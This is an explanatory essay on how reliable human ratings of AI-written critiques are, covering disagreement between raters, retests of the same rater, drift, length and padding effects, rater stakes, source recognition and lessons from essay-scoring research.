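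Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue for keeping the individual judgments. They hold that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to agreement, and that many people's labels of the same item show the range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) develops this approach and says that majority voting creates artificial data by hiding ambiguity. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research on data labelling and call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

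In critic training, the choice between taking a majority vote and keeping all the votes affects what the reward model learns. Suppose all four raters scored a second critique of the same position 0.5. Cooper would prefer the second critique, and the other three would prefer the one about legs. A majority vote would treat the majority's preference as certain, whereas with all the votes the reward model would learn that about three raters in four share it.

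But disagreement doesn't always come from reasonable differences in interpretation. Another position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, but the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. If hurried human raters made the same mistake, treating their scores as a legitimate perspective would teach a critic to write bad objections.

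Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, try to reconcile the two views by distinguishing three kinds of task. When the answer can be read directly from the text, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error. When guidelines can define the categories but some items are ambiguous, some disagreement is reasonable. When people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, disagreement is information that researchers should keep, though Kraus and Kroll add that some of it still comes from inattention or unclear instructions.

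A single critique can involve all of these. Anyone can check whether the critique about freedom mentions a government. Judging whether it attacks a central claim requires interpreting the position, and the rubric gives fairly precise rules for this. Whether the comparison is convincing depends on the rater's intuitions. A survey of what most people find intuitive could turn part of the disagreement into a factual question. It would distinguish a rater who misjudges the average person from one who has a different intuition.

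Kraus and Kroll also warn against removing disagreement by adding rules. They retell the story of researchers who wanted high agreement on how violent television programmes were, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. The rubric for critiques carries some of the same risk. If a position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, raters must give a centrality of 0 to the objection that the first system elects more extreme candidates. They can apply this rule consistently, but someone choosing a voting system might consider the objection important.

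Reidsma and Carletta (2008) show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that a machine-learning system can tolerate unreliable labels if the disagreement between raters looks like random noise. If the disagreement follows a pattern, the system can learn the pattern as though it were real, and its measured performance will look better than it should.

This makes it important to know whether Cooper's low score for the critique about freedom was a one-off. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an AI judge trained on the expert ratings. Because those ratings are uncertain, the training target is a bell curve around each expert score, so the judge is penalised only slightly for near misses. This handles small random errors, but training on a curve centred on Cooper's 0.35 would still teach the judge that 0.70, the score two other experts gave, is a worse answer.

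If Cooper is generally harder to persuade with such comparisons, a judge trained on her scores will learn the same tendency, and tests against her other scores would then reward it. Cooper and colleagues used only her ratings in their main ranking of AI judges. Even in the larger 2026 dataset, the experts' "average" is one person's score for more than half of the critiques. Scoring the judge separately against each of the other raters would help reveal whether it had learned one rater's tendencies. Another check is to ask the same rater again and see whether the answer is stable, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes for labelling in general.

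## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Separating a rater's lasting taste from momentary noise requires a retest, in which the same rater judges the same critique again some days later without seeing the earlier answer. Cooper's re-check of her own scores was not such a retest, because she aimed to correct them.

Raters can look more consistent than they are if they remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, warn that this probably affects repeats within a single session. *Consistency is Key* found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Most of those that made clear how much time passed between ratings had repeated the items in the same session. The paper also describes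 two earlier studies that varied this gap. Consistency fell steadily between one week and one month in one study, and between a few minutes and a few days in the other.

Learning, by contrast, can lower self-agreement. If a rater finds out between sessions that the Python function doesn't crash when a file is missing, they should lower their score for the critique that says it does. A retest would record this improvement as inconsistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study where this could happen, because people labelled the same texts before and after a long labelling job. Low self-agreement could then mean that the raters were careless or that they learned from the job. For critiques, a developer could tell these apart by checking both sets of ratings against reference flaws, since learning should make the second set more accurate.

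### Repeated judgments of AI answers

Studies that ask the same person to rate the same critique, code review or peer review twice are hard to find. According to *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, attempts to improve ratings of human-written peer reviews have aimed to get different editors to agree, and have achieved only modest reliability. The closest studies retest ratings of AI answers, which people may judge more or less consistently than critiques.

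For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

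| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers judged slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they built and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with strong preferences. People probably change slight preferences more often than strong ones, but the retest is weak evidence for this. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about −7 to 37 points.

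Keeping only strong preferences also doesn't remove the noise, since participants failed to repeat about a quarter of those. Some of these changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite preference. The true rate of change could also be higher, because participants answered a small number of questions about their own lives and may have remembered their answers. For critiques, discarding slight preferences would also remove many comparisons between strong critics, since many of these are close.

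Raters were more consistent in another retest. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two answers swapped. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed a score by more than one point. Two different raters came within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time.

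At face value, these results suggest that the raters differed from each other much more than each rater's own answers varied. But the repeats came in the same session as the originals, so raters may have remembered their first answers. Judging similarity also doesn't require deciding which answer is better, so there is less room for a rater's priorities to shift.

### Identical items and similar ones

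Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the ratings used to train AI models don't reflect stable opinions at all. They propose four tests of a rater's consistency:

- **Temporal:** the rater judges the same item at another time.
- **Framing:** the rater judges the same content in different words.
- **Order:** the rater compares the same two answers in the opposite order.
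- **Cross-item:** the rater judges several items that involve the same value.

Only the temporal test is a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret failing it as a sign that the rater has no real opinion, and failing the framing test as a sign that the rater forms an opinion on the spot.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI replies in conversations, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

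Neither figure is a retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same prompt and reply, and only 44 of those also came from the same AI model. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 pairs because the scores differed, so the pairs can't show how often people score an identical reply consistently.

The 44 cases do show how much one person's scores for the same answer can change. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rater could also find a terse critique focused one day and thin the next. But the earlier part of the conversation may also have differed between ratings, which could justify different scores. For example, "You're welcome"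 can deserve a low score after bad advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a larger set of pairs matched by prompt alone, so a rater who gives 90 to a good reply and 30 to a bad reply to the same prompt would count as inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These ratings are sensible, but they make up roughly 44% of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure.

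The other three pairs are better evidence because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests in each pair to be equivalent. Scores still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, which shows that they are sensitive to wording. This matters for critiques because two critics often make the same objection in different words. *FABLES* (2024) similarly compared how one person labelled claims with the same meaning in the first and last of five AI book summaries. Raters are less likely to recognise a reworded claim than an identical one, but if their answer changes, the cause could be either the wording or the occasion.

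### How self-agreement limits agreement between raters

Suppose a rater who compares the same two critiques on two separate days makes the same choice 80% of the time. A second rater with exactly the same tastes, who makes slips just as often, will also agree with the first 80% of the time, because the second rater's choice is like the first rater's choice on another day.

The same reasoning works for raters with different tastes. Let p be the probability that one rater prefers critique a on a random occasion, and let q be the same probability for another rater. If their slips are independent, they disagree with probability

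p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average rate at which the two raters disagree with themselves. The second term comes from the lasting difference between them and can't be negative. So, on average, raters can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves.

Saunders and colleagues found 75% agreement, which leaves 25% disagreement. If each rater would have repeated a choice 80% of the time, momentary noise could account for 20 of those 25 percentage points and lasting differences in taste for only 5. If self-agreement were 90%, noise could account for 10 points and taste for 15. Without a retest of those raters, we can't tell from the 75% figure which split is closer to the truth.

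Researchers have measured both kinds of agreement for other text-labelling tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had 22 bilingual people label texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. For *Consistency is Key*, 16 people repeated four tasks after two weeks, using texts that earlier labellers had often disagreed about. The last column below applies the formula to their results:

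| Task | Same rater twice | Two different raters | Share of disagreement that could be noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 74.5% | 64.2% | 71% |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |

On all five tasks, most of the apparent disagreement between people also appeared when the same person answered twice. These shares are upper estimates of momentary noise, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons or adopted a different standard. Even so, a developer who treats every split vote on critiques as a difference in values could be badly wrong.

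On the hate speech task, individual raters' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone who labeled at random, but chose "hateful" equally often both times, would match their earlier labels at least half the time on average. Self-agreement of 20% therefore suggests that the rater changed standards completely or mixed up the labels. The group's majority verdict was much more stable, staying the same on 88.4% of the texts.

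Some judgments are far easier to repeat. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one expert repeated more than 99% of grammatical labels for medieval Latin after weeks or months, though its author considers this an upper bound because the repeated phrases were formulaic. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Raters of critiques might likewise be consistent about whether a critique names a known bug, but much less so about how serious the bug is.

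It is harder to tell why a particular item is unstable. *Consistency is Key* proposes that if raters disagree with each other but each gives consistent answers, the item probably invites different perspectives, and that if raters also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their final categories did not explain the raters' agreement rates.

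Noise in ratings also limits a model's measured accuracy at predicting them. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, while participants repeated 73.9% of such preferences. The best possible predictor would always name the answer that a participant chooses more often. Without ties, its accuracy would be between 74% and 85%, depending on how the noise is spread across pairs. The model may therefore be closer to the best possible accuracy than it appears.

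### Using retests to check raters

Developers can also use retests for quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which raters label some pairs twice and the developer can base the raters' pay on how often their two labels match. This checks whether raters are careful without needing an expert, but a rater who always prefers the longer critique would also pass. Paying for consistency could encourage simple rules like this, so the developer would also need reference flaws to check the labels against.

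Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, for a total of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the 95% margin of error for a rater whose true self-agreement is 80% would be about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone answering at random, but not to distinguish a good rater from an average one. Combining repeats from many raters gives a much better estimate of the noise in the whole dataset.

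### Drift, fatigue and order

Random slips tend to average out, but a gradual change in a rater's standards can create false differences between critics. Suppose a rater becomes half a point stricter over a month. If the rater scores one critic's work in the first week and another's in the last, the second critic will seem half a point worse. Mixing their critiques in random order prevents this.

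Showing raters some items twice without their knowledge can help detect whether their standards drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled passages and unknowingly saw 80 of them again. One gave the same label to 61 passages and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to establish a trend.

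The second person's overall rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of papers. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue probably doesn't explain the rise. But the researchers had analysed the first batch before labelling of the second began, so knowing the early results may have influenced the later labels.

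Fatigue could still matter for critiques, because checking claims takes effort. A tired rater may stop testing whether reported bugs are real, which would favour critiques that make confident false claims. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* tracks the time people spend on each text, but people may speed up because they are more skilled or less careful. Including critiques with known false claims throughout the job would show whether raters get worse at catching those claims.

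Timing may also affect agreement between raters. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the raters labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. A shared session could explain part of this gap, but a kappa of 0.98 is so high that the raters may not have worked independently. The raters also spread their work over more days in later batches, when they were under more academic pressure and may have labelled less carefully as a result.

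A rater's score could also depend on the previous critique. An average critique may seem weak after an excellent one. Direct tests of this in critique ratings are hard to find, but researchers could easily run one by showing the same critique to some raters after a strong critique and to others after a weak one. If every rater sees the critiques in the same order, the effect would push all their scores in the same direction and make them agree more. A retest in that order would repeat the effect and make the ratings look stable.

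## Errors that many raters make in the same direction

Raters can score consistently and agree with each other but still be wrong, because the same feature of a critique may mislead all of them. Suppose a critique deserves a 4, but raters tend to score it half a point too high because it is long, and individual scores vary around 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. With nine raters, the 95% confidence interval for the average score is roughly 3.7 to 5.3, which includes the correct score. With 100 raters, it narrows to about 4.3 to 4.7 and excludes the correct score. Adding raters averages out the individual variation but not the shared error, so the wrong score looks more certain.

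Taking a majority vote doesn't reliably remove errors that many raters share. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. With an average of 5.5 votes per sentence, the majority was right only 80.6% of the time, so the mistakes must have clustered on the same sentences. Raters may have been guessing on some of these and misled in the same way on others.

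Researchers can detect a shared error by changing a feature that should not affect the scores and checking whether it does, or by comparing the scores with known faults.

### Padding that raised scores

Goldberg and colleagues took one human-written review of each of ten NeurIPS 2022 papers and made a longer version by hand, without adding anything useful. They copied in the paper's abstract, repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and opened sections by restating their headings. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly gave each of 458 evaluators, none of whom had handled the paper, either the original or the padded version of one review.

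The padded versions averaged 4.29 on the seven-point scale, 0.56 higher than the originals' 3.73. A randomly chosen evaluator of the padded version would give a higher score than a randomly chosen evaluator of the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Based on the same study's estimate of the variance in review quality, padding would lift an average review above about 77% of the others.

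The evaluators also rated four criteria on five-point scales, and padding raised the scores for all of them. Coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points, followed by constructiveness (0.37), substantiation (0.31) and understanding (0.25). Coverage means whether the review addresses all the required aspects, so padding will mislead an evaluator who judges it by how full each section looks. But repeating an abstract does not support a criticism any better, so a good general impression seems to have raised the scores for the other criteria too.

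Goldberg and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so better reviewers writing more or lenient evaluators receiving the longer texts can't explain the difference. But the longer versions averaged nearly three times the length of the shorter ones, so the trial doesn't show what a few extra sentences would do. The 95% confidence interval of 60% to 69% also accounts only for the choice of evaluators, and a different set of ten reviews might have given a different result.

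Each evaluator saw only one version, whereas raters who train critics usually compare critiques side by side. Someone who saw both versions of a review would notice that they make the same points and might prefer the shorter one. But two critiques usually make different points, which makes padding harder to spot, so side-by-side comparison probably only partly protects raters from being swayed by padding.

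Agreement statistics would not have revealed the problem. If a conference padded a random half of its reviews, the reliability of a single rating would rise from 0.41 to about 0.44.

### Raters with a stake in the result

Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors gave higher scores to reviews that favoured their papers. They could not assign recommendations at random, so they compared 418 pairs of existing reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter, and the average scores from other evaluators were within a point of each other. Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average.

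Differences in length are too small to explain much of this gap. The favourable reviews are also unlikely to have been much better, since other evaluators didn't strongly tend to prefer them. But authors know their own papers best, and some may have noticed that a negative reviewer had misunderstood a proof when outsiders missed this. An experiment could distinguish this from wounded pride, although the existing data can't, by showing authors the same review with different recommendations attached.

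The gap is visible only because people other than authors rated the same reviews. A paper's co-authors could agree closely about which of its reviews were good and all be biased in the same way.

A similar bias may have affected the survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. At the AAAI-26 conference, every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to human ones. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, and the differences were larger among authors than among reviewers and conference officials. But the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and authors may have rated them higher partly because none recommended rejection. The survey was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

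Raters can also have a stake in a critique they wrote. CriticGPT's contractors, for example, rated critiques made from their own bug descriptions. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally considered a model's critique more helpful. Since a contractor's own critique named the inserted bug, the inflated scores often went to a critique that deserved to win. But the reward model could also have learned to favour anything written like a contractor's bug description. When evaluating the finished critics, McAleese and colleagues made sure nobody rated their own work.

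### Length in AI critiques

A longer AI critique often contains more of value. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. A rater who favours length will therefore often pick the more thorough critique but overlook false claims. McAleese and colleagues told their contractors to favour concise critiques, which should have weakened any preference for length.

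It is still hard to tell how much length contributed to preferences for AI critiques. In part of the CriticGPT data, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and human ones 126. Raters preferred CriticGPT to human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, about as often as padding alone won at NeurIPS. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, so its lead may not be due to length. But a 63% preference is not strong evidence of better content by itself, and McAleese and colleagues warn that preference rates may overstate a model's quality because of its style.

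Newer AI reviews can be much longer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had three models review papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Their reviews averaged 1,893 to 3,447 words, depending on the model, compared with 454 for human reviews. But the gap depends on how people use the models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports an average of 507 words for ICLR reviews classified as fully AI-generated and 424 for the rest.

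Chen and colleagues point out that several studies favouring AI feedback compared it with much shorter human feedback. In their own data, however, the teaching assistant who wrote the longest messages scored below the AI, and another who wrote fairly briefly scored near the top. Their raters used a detailed rubric, which may have reduced the influence of length.

Some people want more detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature that most influenced which AI answers people rewarded, and 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants in *tAIfa* (2025) gave short AI-written feedback on teamwork the lowest ratings, but the longer messages may have contained more advice. Respondents at AAAI-26, by contrast, complained that the AI reviews were too long.

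Repeating the NeurIPS trial with AI critiques would show whether raters value the extra detail or are just impressed by length, but such experiments are hard to find. Replacing people with AI judges may not solve the problem, since Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges also favoured longer answers.

### Whether a critique informs or persuades

In the CriticGPT work, contractors substantially marked down 24% of the "flawless" answers that the critic had flagged, compared with 6% on a second look without a critique. The critiques may have helped people notice real faults or led them to see faults that weren't there.

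CriticGPT chose which answers to flag, and that selection could also explain part of the gap. Suppose it flagged a quarter of all the answers, including all of the 6% that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. The rate among flagged answers would then be 6/25, or 24%, even if nobody had read a critique. CriticGPT is unlikely to have been so selective, but it probably flagged worse answers than average.

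A fairer test would take the flagged answers and show the critique to a random half of the contractors. It could also measure persuasion by including convincing critiques of invented faults and counting how often people accept them.

In a related experiment on fact-checking, Jain and colleagues chose 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on it too much, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence also did better when the AI was right, but did no worse when it was wrong.

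A critique usually states a verdict and argues for it, so it is closer to the kind of help that misled people. If the result also holds for critiques of code, a critic that gives an input that makes the program fail would mislead people less than one that confidently asserts there is a bug. But checking a factual sentence is simpler than judging a program, and people do not always follow bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

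A critique that persuades everyone who reads it also brings their judgments closer together. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a paper after reading the same AI critique of it and gave 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The standard deviation fell from about 2.1 to 0.5, while the average changed by only half a point. Four scores are too few to support a general conclusion, but they illustrate how a shared influence can make scores look much more reliable, whether the critique informed its readers or misled them.

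### Tests against known answers

McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques help people reach the right answer. They collected difficult contest-style programming problems and, for each one, found an AI-written program that passed the tests and another that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program without running any code. Seeing AI critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices.

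McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to generate many programs to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but they generated only one critique of each program, using an early version of the critic that could not spot the remaining bugs. The average could also hide a mix of critiques that helped and critiques that misled. Critics in 2026 are far more capable than that early model, so the result is weak evidence about them, but repeating the test would still be useful.

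Wen and colleagues had more encouraging results on exam questions with known answers. The AI model Qwen2.5-7B first answered 46% of school mathematics questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers got 53% right, and people who judged the model's own critiques got 56% right. The test used few questions, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. The mistakes of a fairly weak model may also be easier to spot than those in programs selected for being hard to judge.

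Neither experiment measured whether the critiques that raters liked were the ones that found real faults. Callaham and colleagues (1998) provide some evidence on this for human reviewers. Journal editors scored each review from 1 to 5, and 124 of the reviewers also assessed a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws. Reviewers with higher average scores reported more of the flaws, with a correlation of 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones.

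The ratings therefore had some validity, but the 0.53 is the correlation between a reviewer's average rating over many reviews and the number of flaws they found in one test manuscript. An average is less noisy than a single rating. If each reviewer had about ten rated reviews, the intraclass correlation of 0.44 that Callaham and colleagues report implies that the rating of one ordinary review would correlate at only about 0.37 with the number of flaws its writer found.

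The correlation also doesn't show that editors recognised good criticisms. Careful reviewers may write longer reviews, so an editor who rewarded only length might have ranked the reviewers in much the same way. Length is a reasonable clue to the quality of a person's review, because each extra paragraph takes work, but it is a much weaker clue for a model that can add paragraphs with almost no effort.

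Developers could run a stricter version of this test on AI critiques by inserting bugs into programs and asking people to rate critiques of the code without seeing descriptions of the bugs. If critiques that name the bug don't score higher, the raters are missing the quality that matters most. McAleese and colleagues showed raters the descriptions, which improved agreement but made the ratings a poor measure of how well people judge critiques unaided.

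### When raters can tell who wrote a critique

Hiding the source of a critique is meant to stop raters from favouring people or AI, but it fails if raters can recognise the source from the writing. Cooper and colleagues hid the source for all but some early ratings, yet it was often obvious that a language model had written a critique. In their dataset, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. A rater could come to expect a weak critique whenever the prose sounded like a model's, and not notice the habit because the expectation was often correct.

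The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues may also have recognised AI reviews by their format. Each AI criticism consisted of a claim followed by quotations with comments, while human criticisms could be just a few sentences. The AI format did not guarantee a good score, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro both used it and were rated differently. Among criticisms that were correct and at least marginally significant, scientists judged the evidence sufficient for an average of 97.1% of GPT-5.2's, 92.2% of the top-rated human's and 89.5% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's.

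Agreement between raters can't show whether the format influenced these judgments. When a second scientist rated part of the material, the two scientists agreed on 88.0% of verdicts about evidence, but kappa was only 0.12 because nearly all the verdicts were favourable. The same pattern would appear if the format had impressed both scientists.

People's ability to recognise AI writing varies widely. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students correctly identified whether feedback came from a person or an AI every time in a writing course, but only about 70% of the time in an operating systems course. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes several studies in which people did little or no better than chance. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who were never told whether their guesses were correct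 were wrong more often when they felt more certain.

Developers can measure how often raters recognize a critique's source by asking them to guess it after scoring. But a correlation between the guesses and the scores would not prove bias, because raters may have based their guesses on quality. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) notes that people tend to attribute high-quality feedback to human experts regardless of who wrote it.

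Experiments that change only what people are told about the source avoid this problem. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes one in which Nazaretsky and colleagues had university students rate feedback before and after learning who had written it. Students rated AI feedback less favourably afterwards, especially on how genuine it seemed. Labels on other kinds of text have had less consistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites experiments in which an AI label lowered people's ratings of a text and others in which it made no significant difference.

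Labels also affect only people who believe them. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 people AI-written feedback on coding exercises and told 50 of them that it came from a human teaching assistant, but 23 of the 50 did not believe this. An experiment that compares everyone by the label they received could therefore underestimate how much people's beliefs about the source matter.

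These studies mostly involve students or general readers, and trained raters of critiques may react differently. If they react the same way, they would score an AI critique lower when they recognise it as AI-written but higher for its length, so a comparison with human critiques could be wrong in either direction. In a comparison between two AI critics, a general prejudice against AI would affect both about equally if raters recognise both, but a preference for length would still favour the one that writes more.

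## What essay scoring found about raters and tasks

Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, trace research on unreliable essay ratings back to British school examinations of the 1930s, when 400,000 to 500,000 children a year competed for secondary-school places. Examiners have since paid readers to score essays and used the scores to decide who gets a place or which course a student takes.

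An essay has no answer key, so its readers have to combine several qualities into one score, as raters of critiques do. In this comparison, the student corresponds to the critic model, the essay to the critique, the topic to the program or argument being critiqued, and the reader to the rater. *The Assessment of Writing Ability* (Cooper, 1984) reviewed established testing programmes and found that essay scores were typically far less reliable than multiple-choice scores.

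### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) studied how people grade when nobody tells them what to look for. Fifty-three English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, even though the students' ability varied widely, which should have made agreement easier. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

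The 94% exaggerates how much the readers disagreed, because it rises with the number of readers. If the grades had a standard deviation of 2 overall, a correlation of 0.31 between readers would leave a standard deviation of about 1.7 among the grades for one paper. Fifty-three such grades would typically span seven or eight points. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 53 grades would still have a reliability of about 0.96. The readers therefore shared a view of good writing, although one reader's grade was a poor measure of it.

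Diederich and his co-authors looked for patterns in the disagreement using factor analysis, which identifies groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five such groups, or "schools of thought". They concluded from the readers' comments that the schools gave different weight to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Haswell and Elliot note that one general factor could account for the correlations among the schools, so the schools differed in emphasis within a broadly shared standard.

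In an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found strong general agreement among 20 readers, along with three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance. They had only 38 essays, so the correlation between two unrelated readers could easily differ from zero by 0.16. With 300 papers, the typical error is about 0.06, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 1961 schools.

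The readers' professions did not explain which of them agreed with each other. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of only lawyers would not have shared a standard particular to lawyers. A developer who hires only security engineers to rate critiques may likewise get some who reward completeness and others who mainly punish false alarms, and the proportion of each will affect which critiques are rated best.

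### More topics or more readers

Diederich and his co-authors used many readers but did not study how the same student's work varied between topics. In 1966, Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman published a study for the US College Board that covered both. According to Haswell and Elliot, each student wrote five essays, and five readers scored each essay on a three-level scale. The researchers concluded that quick, overall scoring was reliable, but their conclusion applies to 25 readings per student, far more than is practical for most examinations.

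Brown (2007), in *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*, shows what happens with fewer. At the University of Hawaiʻi, 6,875 new students each wrote two essays for a placement test, one responding to a text and one drawing on personal experience. At least two faculty members read each essay. From Brown's variance estimates, a single score divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
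|---|---|
| Student, across topics | 30% |
| Student doing better on one topic than the other | 22% |
| Reader's leniency, taste and noise | 48% |

Leniency is in the last row because different readers scored different students, so the analysis could not separate it. Although this row is the largest, spreading readings over more topics is better than spending them all on one, because more readings of the same essay don't average out the topic effect. Brown's coefficients for measuring a student's general ability show the difference:

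| Total readings per student | One topic | Two topics | Four topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Even with unlimited readers, one topic would give only 0.57, about the same as two readers for each of two essays. With 25 readings, as in the College Board study, Brown's estimates predict 0.82 for five topics and five readers each, but 0.55 for 25 readers of a single essay. (Brown gives 0.63 as the coefficient for the actual test, but that figure assumes four readings per topic. The test had two, which gives 0.56.)

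Using more topics helps only in measuring the student. Two readings of an essay have a reliability of about 0.68 as a measure of that essay, but only 0.39 as a measure of the student. More tasks therefore help a developer compare critic models, but they don't make the labels for critiques of any one program more accurate.

Older studies also found that students' work varied a great deal. Haswell and Elliot describe several:

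- In 1946, Paul Diederich reported that a quarter of students at the University of Chicago got a different score when they wrote a second essay three weeks later. He thought that scores on different topics would never correlate above 0.55.
- In Edinburgh in 1951, Finlayson estimated that three examiners would reach a reliability of 0.79 with one essay per child and 0.88 with two.
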